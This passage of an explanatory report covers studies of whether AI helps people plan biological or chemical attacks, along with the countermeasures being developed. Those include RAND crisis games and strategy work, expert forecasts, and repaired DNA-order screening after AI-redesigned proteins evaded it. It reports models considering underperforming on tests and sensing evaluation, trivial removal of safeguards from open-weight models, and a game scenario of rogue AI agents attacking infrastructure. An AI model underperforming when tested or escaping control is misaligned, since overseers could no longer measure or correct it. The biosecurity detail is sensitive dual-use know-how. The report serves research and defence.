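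Participants in the trial didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or connect the separate tasks into one complete process, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project. But later models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

### Uplift trials in developers' 2026 system cards

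AI companies run trials of their own and describe them in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic described newer trials in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic added more in its June card for Claude Mythos 5:

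| Model | Written task | People with the model | People without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that scientists have already described | 12 biologists | 6 | Better protocols than without AI, but none complete |
| Mythos Preview | Plan for a catastrophic biological attack | 10 biologists | None | No plan that graders thought both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed |
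| Mythos 5 | Plan involving a new chemical agent | 7 chemists | 3 | Moderate uplift, with physical and production problems unsolved |
| Mythos 5 | Plan for a catastrophic biological attack | 5 teams of three | None reported | Moderate to high uplift by the teams' own account, but critical gaps in every plan |

Unlike the laboratory study, these trials used biologists and chemists with doctorates or equivalent training, though not in weapons, and had them write documents instead of doing experiments. In the April trials they had at most 16 hours. A good document is easier to produce than a working experiment, as Anthropic stressed about the virus protocol. The trials therefore give much better evidence of whether a model can fill gaps in an educated person's knowledge than of whether it can turn a novice into a laboratory worker.

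The protocol trial has the strongest design of the four. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have made the whole procedure fail. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which missed that threshold but was significantly better than the group with only the internet. Anthropic therefore measured a clear uplift in written protocols, while RAND and Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift in their main comparisons.

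But these averages are noisy. Among the other groups in the same trial, people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been worse for this purpose, but the earlier group also had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours. With about ten people in each group, a few strong or weak participants can also change the average.

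Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human partner. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols that people wrote with its help. The usual measure of uplift doesn't capture this result, because nobody was using the model. If the model alone does as well as a biologist using it, the biologist's knowledge no longer limits the quality of a written plan.

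More recent exercises often have no comparison group and instead ask people to estimate what would have happened without AI. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 that seven of nine participants in one exercise thought the task impossible without the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar figures from the next card. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Such estimates cost less than a second group of scientists but are much weaker evidence. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became steadily more confident that it would have helped them, although the measured difference was small.

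Experts can disagree just as widely in their ratings. In the September exercise, three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

The models' own behaviour may also distort the results. Anthropic found that even Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of tasks, though the company thought this hardly affected its conclusions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. If a model performs worse when it detects a test, the trial will underestimate how much the model could help an attacker.

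Anthropic uses these trials, along with automated tests and expert ratings, to decide which safeguards a model needs. It treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, and puts filters on the version for general release. Its higher threshold is a model that can replace the few experts capable of developing new weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet this threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold either, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have counted as meeting it.

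### Two demonstrations without a comparison group

The best-known demonstration in this field took place in 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small box to a briefing for White House officials. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the box held a dozen test tubes with the ingredients for something that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had questioned ChatGPT and packed the tubes, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*.

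The box showed that a 2023 chatbot would give an expert accurate instructions and that the expert could then collect the materials, but not that a novice could do the same. Esvelt knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial chose the right materials about as often with AI as without it. No one repeated the task with a search engine and a library for comparison. The materials in the tubes were also unassembled, so the demonstration stopped before the stage where most of those novices failed.

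Rocco Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, began testing language models for their developers in February 2023. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that this work included controlled experiments as well as red-teaming. Officials can understand a physical demonstration, such as a box of test tubes, more quickly than a statistical result from an experiment. In Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Casagrande said that the models were more capable than he had expected.

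The briefing's effect on policy is hard to isolate. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced AI to test whether their systems could help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. AI companies were giving the government similar warnings that year, so he might well have issued the order without the briefing. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later RAND commentary describes the briefing as a powerful message to security officials and points to defensive measures in the US AI Action Plan and to the priority given to chemical and biological defence in Britain's 2025 defence review.

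A study of chemical weapons from a year earlier, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), used a different kind of AI. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had a program that proposed new drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to a conference on the misuse of new technology. For the conference, Fabio Urbina and colleagues had the program look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic.

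Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules, so all 40,000 are predictions, and some must be wrong. Someone who wanted to use one would still need a way to produce it, the ingredients, and the skill to make it without being killed. Attackers also have little need for new molecules because known ones are deadly enough, although a new one might not be on any list of controlled substances. The exercise showed that people who already had such a drug-design program could redirect it with very little effort. Urbina and colleagues admitted that in decades of using computers to design drugs, they had hardly thought about this possibility.

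The paper drew wide attention, and Mouton and colleagues cited it among the discussions that their own study was meant to inform. It proposed countermeasures including controlled access to such programs, a hotline for reporting suspected misuse and ethics training for students. At the time these ranked only as ideas on the four-level scale, but that was more than most of the controlled studies produced, because Urbina and colleagues were free to discuss what should follow.

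### The missing defenders

No team in the attack-planning and laboratory trials was assigned to stop the participants. The RAND scenarios constrained the attackers but included no opponent who could react, and the laboratory staff knew what the novices were doing. The scores and success rates therefore describe the threat without any defensive response.

Suppose that AI raises the chance that an attacker completes one difficult step from 10% to 14%, and that all the other steps always succeed. A trial of that step would correctly show that success had become 1.4 times as likely. But if suppliers meanwhile begin to catch half of all attackers when they order materials, the chance of completing the whole route falls to 7%, which is lower than the original 10% despite the help from AI. Mouton and colleagues make a related point using a terrorism database, which lists 36 attacks with biological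 weapons among 209,706 attacks over about 50 years. The median number of deaths was zero. One reason is that terrorists have limited means and must hide from the police.

The studies produced some evidence useful to defenders. In the laboratory trial, novices had difficulty choosing materials and assembling DNA, which suggests where an attacker would need outside help and where defenders might be able to intervene. According to RAND's records, refusals slowed some cells. But neither study deliberately varied a defence. A trial could add a third group that uses the same model with its safeguards switched on. If that group did no better than people with the internet alone, while the group without safeguards did much better, the difference between the two model groups would measure the safeguards' effect.

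Of these studies, the closest to a test of defenders is an exercise that the firm Frontier Design ran for Anthropic in 2026. Six biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic calls this a tabletop exercise, though the teams wrote research plans. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. All the teams used Mythos 5, and two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat every team that had one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

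In September, Anthropic reported a repeat with Mythos 5.1, with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Both rounds had too few teams to say much about which group does better. The more consistent finding is that generalists with AI came close to specialists with AI.

Anthropic read the June result mainly as a warning that if AI can replace scarce expertise in protecting a crop, it may also replace it in designing a weapon. The company counted the exercise among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was near the higher threshold. The result is equally relevant to defence, since a country with few plant-disease specialists might protect its harvest sooner with such help. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much AI helped the defenders. Measuring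 that would require a second set of teams without AI and an opponent who could try to defeat the finished plans.

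## Exercises for defenders only: crisis games and mitigation workshops

RAND, which ran the attack-planning study, has also run exercises with only a blue team, so nobody has the job of defeating the defenders' proposals. In some, people play senior officials during a crisis. In others, specialists spend a day or two working out countermeasures. The defenders have all the time to themselves, whereas the blue panels in Arizona had 15 minutes each. If lack of time is the main reason that defenders produce little, these exercises should produce more.

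### The Day After method

The crisis games follow an older RAND format called the Day After, which RAND researchers described in a 2003 book on defence planning. Since 2025, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has used it for crises involving advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the centre has run hundreds of these games. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) wrote the first after-action report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, and others have followed.

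*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the series. It argues that AGI could have very large effects that nobody can foresee in detail, so the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. Policy is more likely to develop in response to crises, and officials will do better if they have plans ready. Rich Girven, who co-wrote a later report in the series, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

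A game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who don't have to prepare. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. Players speak for their department but don't have to imitate anyone who has held the post. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are much as they are today.

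In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The players discuss what the government should try to achieve, consider options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, they receive another briefing, usually with worse news, and repeat the process. At the end they reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to find out what could have prevented it or reduced its harm.

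A notetaker writes down what the players say they need and also what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and sort the contents into three lists:

- key issues, the judgements on which the players' decisions depended
- capabilities, the things they wanted the government to have
- playbooks, the plans they wanted to find ready and waiting

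Because the lists include needs that players only implied, they are partly the analysts' interpretation.

RAND writes both turns beforehand, so a good decision in the first turn can't prevent the second. As in other tabletop exercises, nobody tests the players' proposals, and no judge rules on them. The two-hour limit lets RAND run the same scenario with many different groups, which Smith and colleagues consider important when nobody knows which kind of expertise a future crisis will require.

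### Ten runs of the Viral Uplift scenario

Viral Uplift is the most relevant of these games to catastrophic misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

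The story combines misuse with an accident. The states and groups in the race deliberately use AI to develop weapons, but nobody intends the pandemic. This affects the choice of countermeasures, because a threat of retaliation may deter a government from using a weapon but can't prevent a virus from leaking from a laboratory.

Shenk and colleagues found that the players' views of the danger, and the policies they recommended, consistently depended on how they judged four issues. One was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. The agencies that watch existing weapons programmes can expand what they already do if AI mostly makes those programmes more productive, but they may be watching the wrong people if it creates new kinds of attackers or viruses.

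Another issue was whether the government should restrict AI models or focus on particular people and states that might misuse them. Watching known suspects is less of a burden on everyone else, but it misses attackers whom nobody has identified. Restrictions on a model hinder those attackers as well, though they affect every honest user.

Players also had to judge the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, meaning what another state would have to do before the United States threatened it or took action. They had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, since much of the knowledge that helps someone design a dangerous virus also helps in developing vaccines and treatments.

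More evidence could help with some of these disagreements. Studies like the randomised laboratory trial provide direct evidence on whether AI makes a major difference, and a larger trial with newer models would narrow the range of reasonable opinion. Evidence alone would not settle the conflict between security and progress, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much research to give up for a small reduction in risk.

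The capabilities that the players wanted included:

- better biological surveillance and early warning
- monitoring and analysis of proliferation, the spread of weapons and the means to make them
- more intelligence and counterintelligence

Their highest priority was biological surveillance, looking for signs of disease in places such as hospitals and sewage. The playbooks in the after-action report suggest how to use the capabilities to deal with the four disputed issues.

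There is a good argument for putting early warning first, as the players did. It is useful whether the virus came from a laboratory accident, a terrorist group or a state, so a government can invest in it without first settling the disputes. But the scenario may also have pushed players towards this answer, because people who have just heard that an outbreak has become a pandemic naturally wish they had known sooner. If the game had opened with a stranger trying to buy laboratory materials, the players might have put checks on suppliers first. Ten runs of the same scenario give a good idea of how different groups react to it, but they can't separate the players' general priorities from the effect of the opening scene.

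All three capabilities also belong mainly to the detection stage, so they depend on countermeasures further along, such as vaccines and protective equipment.

These capabilities rank as ideas on the four-level maturity scale. The players said they wanted early warning, but they didn't design a system to provide it. A design would specify which sewage works and airports to sample, how many genetic sequences to read each day, what result would trigger an alarm, who would receive it and who would pay. RAND didn't ask the players to settle these questions, and a two-hour discussion among people playing cabinet members would be a poor way to do so.

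The players in RAND's games also took an American point of view. NTI (2025), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, held a tabletop exercise on AI and biology for senior leaders from government, industry and research at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. Its report warns that existing arms-control institutions, such as the treaty that bans biological weapons, lack the capabilities and agility to manage the problem. An international response would therefore need more than a decision by the US government.

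### A comparison with the Robot Insurgency games

Robot Insurgency, another scenario in the Day After series, concerns uncontrolled AI agents, not misuse, so its results are not evidence about how well a government would handle people who use AI to cause harm. But Smith and colleagues describe the players' reasoning in detail, which helps explain what this type of game can produce.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are spreading through the world's digital systems and have begun to take over factories.

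The players' recommendations in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about who was responsible would be harmful.

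Some players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in all four runs also wanted the government to get better at tracing attacks that involve AI. Tracing would also be a problem with an engineered virus, since a government can't punish the people who released the virus if it doesn't know where the virus came from.

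Many players thought that existing capabilities were insufficient for an attack of this kind, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. However, RAND had written the scenario to be severe, and most of the players were not officials. RAND's figures for the four runs add up to 50 players, of whom 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and in one run 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. The remaining 17 of the 50 had worked in government, some at very senior levels, and would have known more about what agencies can do in practice.

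The players demanded a targeted shutdown that would turn off the most dangerous connected machines without turning off everything, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could organise it. For a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the US Department of Homeland Security's general categories. Some players suggested that manufacturers build physical switches into the machines, since an attacker who controls the software could ignore an electronic command. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. These contributions were useful, but the targeted shutdown remained an idea because nobody specified which products would need a switch, who could use it, or how to keep attackers from using it.

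The games also exposed disagreements that a plan would have to resolve. In two runs, the players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups agreed that the government needed a message ready, but not on what the message should be.

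Smith and colleagues proposed a better test for later runs, in which some groups would get a capability that earlier groups had wanted, such as fast attribution, and others would not. By comparing the groups, RAND could learn whether the capability changes decisions and how much it helps, but not whether anyone can build it.

### The RAND and Helena workshops

The two workshops that RAND held in 2026 with Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, started from defences instead of a crisis. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first, held in Washington on 14 and 15 January. The 22 participants included AI researchers, people from the biotechnology industry, biosecurity experts and ethicists. They worked in small teams, each asked to develop strong countermeasures,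 which the organisers called mitigations.

The teams worked on different parts of the "risk chain", the series of conditions that could lead from an AI system to biological harm. These parts included the capabilities of AI models, weak points in infrastructure and supply chains, and gaps in governance. The resulting mitigations were a mixture of technical measures, policies, and changes in how organisations operate. For these, the teams identified:

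- dependencies, meaning what else has to be in place before the measure can work
- potential failure modes, meaning how it might go wrong
- trade-offs
- who would be responsible for what
- a preliminary roadmap for putting it into practice

The Arizona organisers had not asked their blue teams for most of this. Asking for dependencies and failure modes is especially valuable in an exercise without attackers, because it makes the defenders look for weaknesses in their own proposals. For instance, a system that combines warnings from several AI companies depends on the companies having permission to share information about their users, and it fails if an attacker uses a model whose developer doesn't take part. A team that has written this down knows what to work on next. But people tend to be less inventive in attacking their own ideas than an opponent would be.

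A second workshop on 7 May had 15 participants. According to RAND, they were specialists in biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign policy, and they first assessed the mitigations from January. This was a form of outside review, although the reviewers mostly knew about policy and might not notice a technical flaw. They then turned the mitigations into implementation plans. Each plan had to cover measures of success, necessary resources, important stakeholders, intended outcomes, dependencies and likely difficulties. RAND described the purpose as moving each mitigation from a "conceptual technical intervention" to a strategy somebody could carry out.

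This division of labour made the May workshop more productive than a discussion that starts from nothing, because participants didn't have to invent countermeasures and could spend the day on who would do what, and with which resources. A plan on the maturity scale requires almost exactly these details. The January mitigations came close because they already had roadmaps and assigned responsibilities, but RAND still regarded them as concepts, and the necessary resources weren't considered until May. The January mitigations therefore count as ideas, and those that received a complete implementation plan in May count as plans.

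The workshops therefore advanced their countermeasures by one level in about four months, further than the Day After games or the Arizona panels got. No workshop can reach the next level by writing alone, because that level requires a prototype.

### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026, RAND (2026) released *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, by Steph Guerra and five co-authors. "Defence in depth" means using several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The team had the worst cases in mind. In a RAND podcast, RAND (2026), Guerra discusses events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has caused about seven million confirmed deaths. Ten times that toll would be about 70 million deaths, within the range of estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic.

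To design the strategy, the authors compared what different kinds of attackers could do at each step towards a weapon, then looked for places where a countermeasure would make the next step harder. The main conclusion, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, is that a person with few resources may fail at a chokepoint where they need information or materials, while a state or a rich organisation may get around such controls entirely. Defenders therefore have to detect the stronger attacker or convince it that an attack isn't worthwhile.

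The nine measures fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Number | What the measures involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for openly available models, and managed access to sensitive AI systems | Attackers can remove safeguards from a model that they have downloaded |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers, including orders for DNA | A buyer can divide purchases among several suppliers |
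| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Each organisation sees only a small part of the pattern |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | Attackers must believe in advance that the response will work |

The deterrence group includes early warning, which the Viral Uplift players wanted most. The players wanted to know about an outbreak sooner. Guerra and her co-authors also hope that an attacker who expects a fast response will see less point in attacking. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* noted how unusual it is to present public-health preparedness as deterrence.

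Deterrence is the least certain part of the strategy. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, summarised a biosecurity workshop where participants discussed why armies and terrorists have almost never used biological weapons. According to the summary, this near-absence has "no good explanation". Technical barriers seemed low to the participants, and deterrence seemed weak. If they are right, nobody can confidently predict how much deterrence the three measures would add. Some attackers, such as a doomsday cult, might care little about punishment and even welcome a slow, chaotic response. Early warning and rapid response would still reduce deaths after an attack or accident, whatever attackers believe.

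Safeguards are also weak on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Guerra's team tested several of these models, and in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) she reports that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading models and that removing their safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist tampering, but Guerra is unsure whether they will ever succeed. The strategy therefore doesn't rely on safeguards alone.

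### How far layers add up

The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail together. With four layers that each stop half of all attackers, and failures that are independent, the share that gets through is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

But if the same well-equipped half of attackers gets past every layer, 50% get through and the last three layers stop no one else. Real attackers are probably somewhere between these extremes. A group that can afford to run its own AI model may also be able to afford to avoid ordinary suppliers. RAND's strategy tries to deal with this by dividing attackers into weaker and stronger kinds, with detection and deterrence meant for those whom access controls miss.

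Sharing warning signs could help detect someone who asks several AI models a few questions each and buys materials from several companies. Each company may have no good reason for suspicion, but their combined records might show a clear pattern. But sharing requires legal clarification and a central system for exchanging information, which no company, agency or country can provide alone. As with any alarm for a very rare event, nearly all of the warnings would concern innocent people.

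The measures also hinder science. Guerra told Axios that openly available biological data and tools concern her more than those that companies keep private. She suggested giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the most sensitive data. Somebody would have to decide who counts as legitimate, and a student or a researcher in a poor country could easily wait longer than someone at a famous university. The Viral Uplift players had faced the same conflict between security and progress.

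The nine measures vary in maturity. Some AI companies already monitor how their models are used and limit access to the most sensitive ones, and many DNA suppliers screen orders, so parts of the strategy were in operation before RAND described it. Safeguards that survive tampering are at best early prototypes, and a shared international warning system is still an idea or a plan. RAND cautions that some measures will take years to build, test and introduce, and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. The strategy's own contribution is to combine the measures, and that combination is still a plan.

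It is unclear how much of this came from the workshops. Four of the strategy's six authors, including Guerra, also helped write the proceedings of the January workshop, and both projects dealt with the same risk, so they probably took account of what they heard there. But RAND's announcement and summary of the strategy describe the comparison of attackers and steps as the method, and don't mention the workshops.

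Several of the ideas are also older. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) collected proposals from many sources and rated them by feasibility and likely impact. Its final list grouped twelve measures into seven strategies. They included better biological surveillance and attribution, enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks on the records behind a DNA order. Attal-Juncqua, who worked on both the workshop and the strategy, was a co-author. RAND posted the paper six days after the January workshop ended, so it was almost certainly finished before the workshop. The paper described practical steps against AI-enabled biological threats as underdeveloped, and the workshops may have contributed more by developing such steps than by finding new ones.

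In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on other expert discussions that also favoured layers of defence, including safeguards on AI models and the screening of DNA orders. This agreement shows a shared view of what to do, but it is weaker evidence that the measures would work, because many of these experts read the same studies and none of the discussions tested a measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledged in its own survey of such measures that many need more research into their effectiveness.

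### Forecasts of what safeguards would achieve

Nobody can test these measures against a series of real biological attacks, so researchers have asked people to estimate their effect. The main attempt, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people without special expertise in the field who have done very well in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

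The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for a series of hypothetical situations, some with more capable AI and some with countermeasures in place. The median answers from the experts were:

| Situation | Estimated risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
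| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

According to these medians, AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza would add 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the two countermeasures would remove 0.85 of them:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

The experts thus thought that the countermeasures could cancel most of the added danger. The calculation is approximate because it subtracts one group median from another, and the result may not match the reduction that any individual expert expected.

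For this estimate, participants also had to imagine that the most capable models were proprietary, so that nobody outside the developer could download them, and that developers had added protections against jailbreaking, the use of tricks to get around a model's safeguards. The DNA rule had to apply in the major economies and cover both customers and their orders. Guerra's findings on open-weight models suggest that the first condition does not hold. If attackers can download a capable model and cheaply remove its safeguards, the drop to 0.4% is too optimistic as a forecast for present safeguards and is better read as an estimate of what much stricter rules might achieve.

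The study covered only part of RAND's strategy. It made estimates for model safeguards and DNA order screening, but not for early warning, which Viral Uplift players put first. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is also about 700 times lower than the 70 million implied by RAND's worst case. Countermeasures that stop an amateur from causing a serious epidemic might do little against an organisation capable of causing a much larger one.

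Forecasters have underestimated how well AI performs on tests and overestimated how much it helps novices in the laboratory. Most participants thought that AI would not match top virologists on the laboratory-problem test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model already did so in April 2025. For the randomised laboratory trial, forecasters expected too much from AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, breaks down the predictions of the 77 people surveyed. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. Their median forecast for novices with AI was a 40% success rate, compared with 16% from superforecasters and an actual rate of about 5%. Because the two errors can offset each other, an expert who makes both could still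 reach a reasonable estimate of the total risk, but only by luck.

The laboratory results changed people's risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a sensible response to one trial with few successes, and forecasters expected AI to become more helpful in later years. If a future trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

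Forecasters disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In the first survey about the trial, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. By comparison, the safeguards in the 2025 study reduced the median expert's estimate by a factor of about three. The forecasters' ranges narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and each other's predictions, which suggests that a direct test of a safeguard could be similarly useful.

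## AI-designed proteins and the repair of DNA-order screening

Between 2023 and 2025, a Microsoft-led team directly tested the screening of DNA orders, one of the two countermeasures in the forecasting study. The team used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer, found that screening software missed many of the designs, and worked with the software's makers to fix it. Unlike the uplift trials and the RAND workshops, this exercise had both attackers and defenders, and it produced repaired software that companies could install.

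### Why DNA makers check orders

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. Cells store the instructions for each protein in DNA. A researcher who wants to study a new protein usually orders the DNA from a company, which makes and ships it within days.

The same service could supply someone who wants a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. By the mid-2000s, private developers were writing screening software that DNA makers could use voluntarily.

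A careful supplier now checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the DNA with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Gammack, who runs one such supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a close match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

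DNA orders are a chokepoint because a design on a computer can't hurt anybody until someone makes it. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that took part in the study, made this point in a Microsoft podcast. Computer security has no equally clear point at which a threat has to become physical.

Screening software is good at detecting the kinds of sequences it was built to detect. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which NIST sent several developers the same test sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool flagged more than 95% of the dangerous ones, and more than 97% of its answers were correct.

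But this method assumes that a dangerous sequence resembles one that is already in the database. AI design tools weaken that assumption, because they can propose a different chain of amino acids that should fold into nearly the same shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, where the words change and the meaning stays. Nobody can add every paraphrase to a database. An average protein has about 300 amino acids, so the number of possible chains of that length is

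20³⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁹⁰

For comparison, the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ particles. Nearly all of the possible protein chains would do nothing useful or harmful, but there is no list of the exceptions.

### A workshop example becomes a confidential report

In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-organiser of the 2017 Arizona workshop, was preparing another workshop, on AI and biosecurity. He wanted a concrete case for the participants, so he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure and got past the screening. Unlike the questions debated in Arizona, this one could be tested by anyone who had the designs and the screening software.

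Wittmann generated thousands of variants of ricin, a plant poison. Horvitz then approached the heads of two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), who agreed to test whether their screening would catch the variants. Virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test ran entirely on computers, and no one had to make the toxin.

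Eric Horvitz and Wittmann wrote up the result in a technical report dated 27 October 2023, according to Horvitz's project page, *The Paraphrase Project*. Greg McKelvey, who led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council, was at the workshop. According to The Tech, he told Horvitz and Wittmann that they probably did not want to distribute the report. They shared it quietly with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government.

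Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security specialists, whose field has long had a procedure for a "zero day", a flaw the defenders don't yet know about. The finder tells the people who can repair the flaw, gives them time to do it, and then publishes. The team modelled its response on the computer emergency response teams that coordinate this kind of work.

The group still had to decide whom to tell. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, a company that makes screening software, kept asking how dangerous the information was and who could safely have it. The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Withholding the information from such people gains little. But being able to repeat the experiment doesn't show good intentions, so the rule makes most sense for people the group already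 had other reasons to trust.

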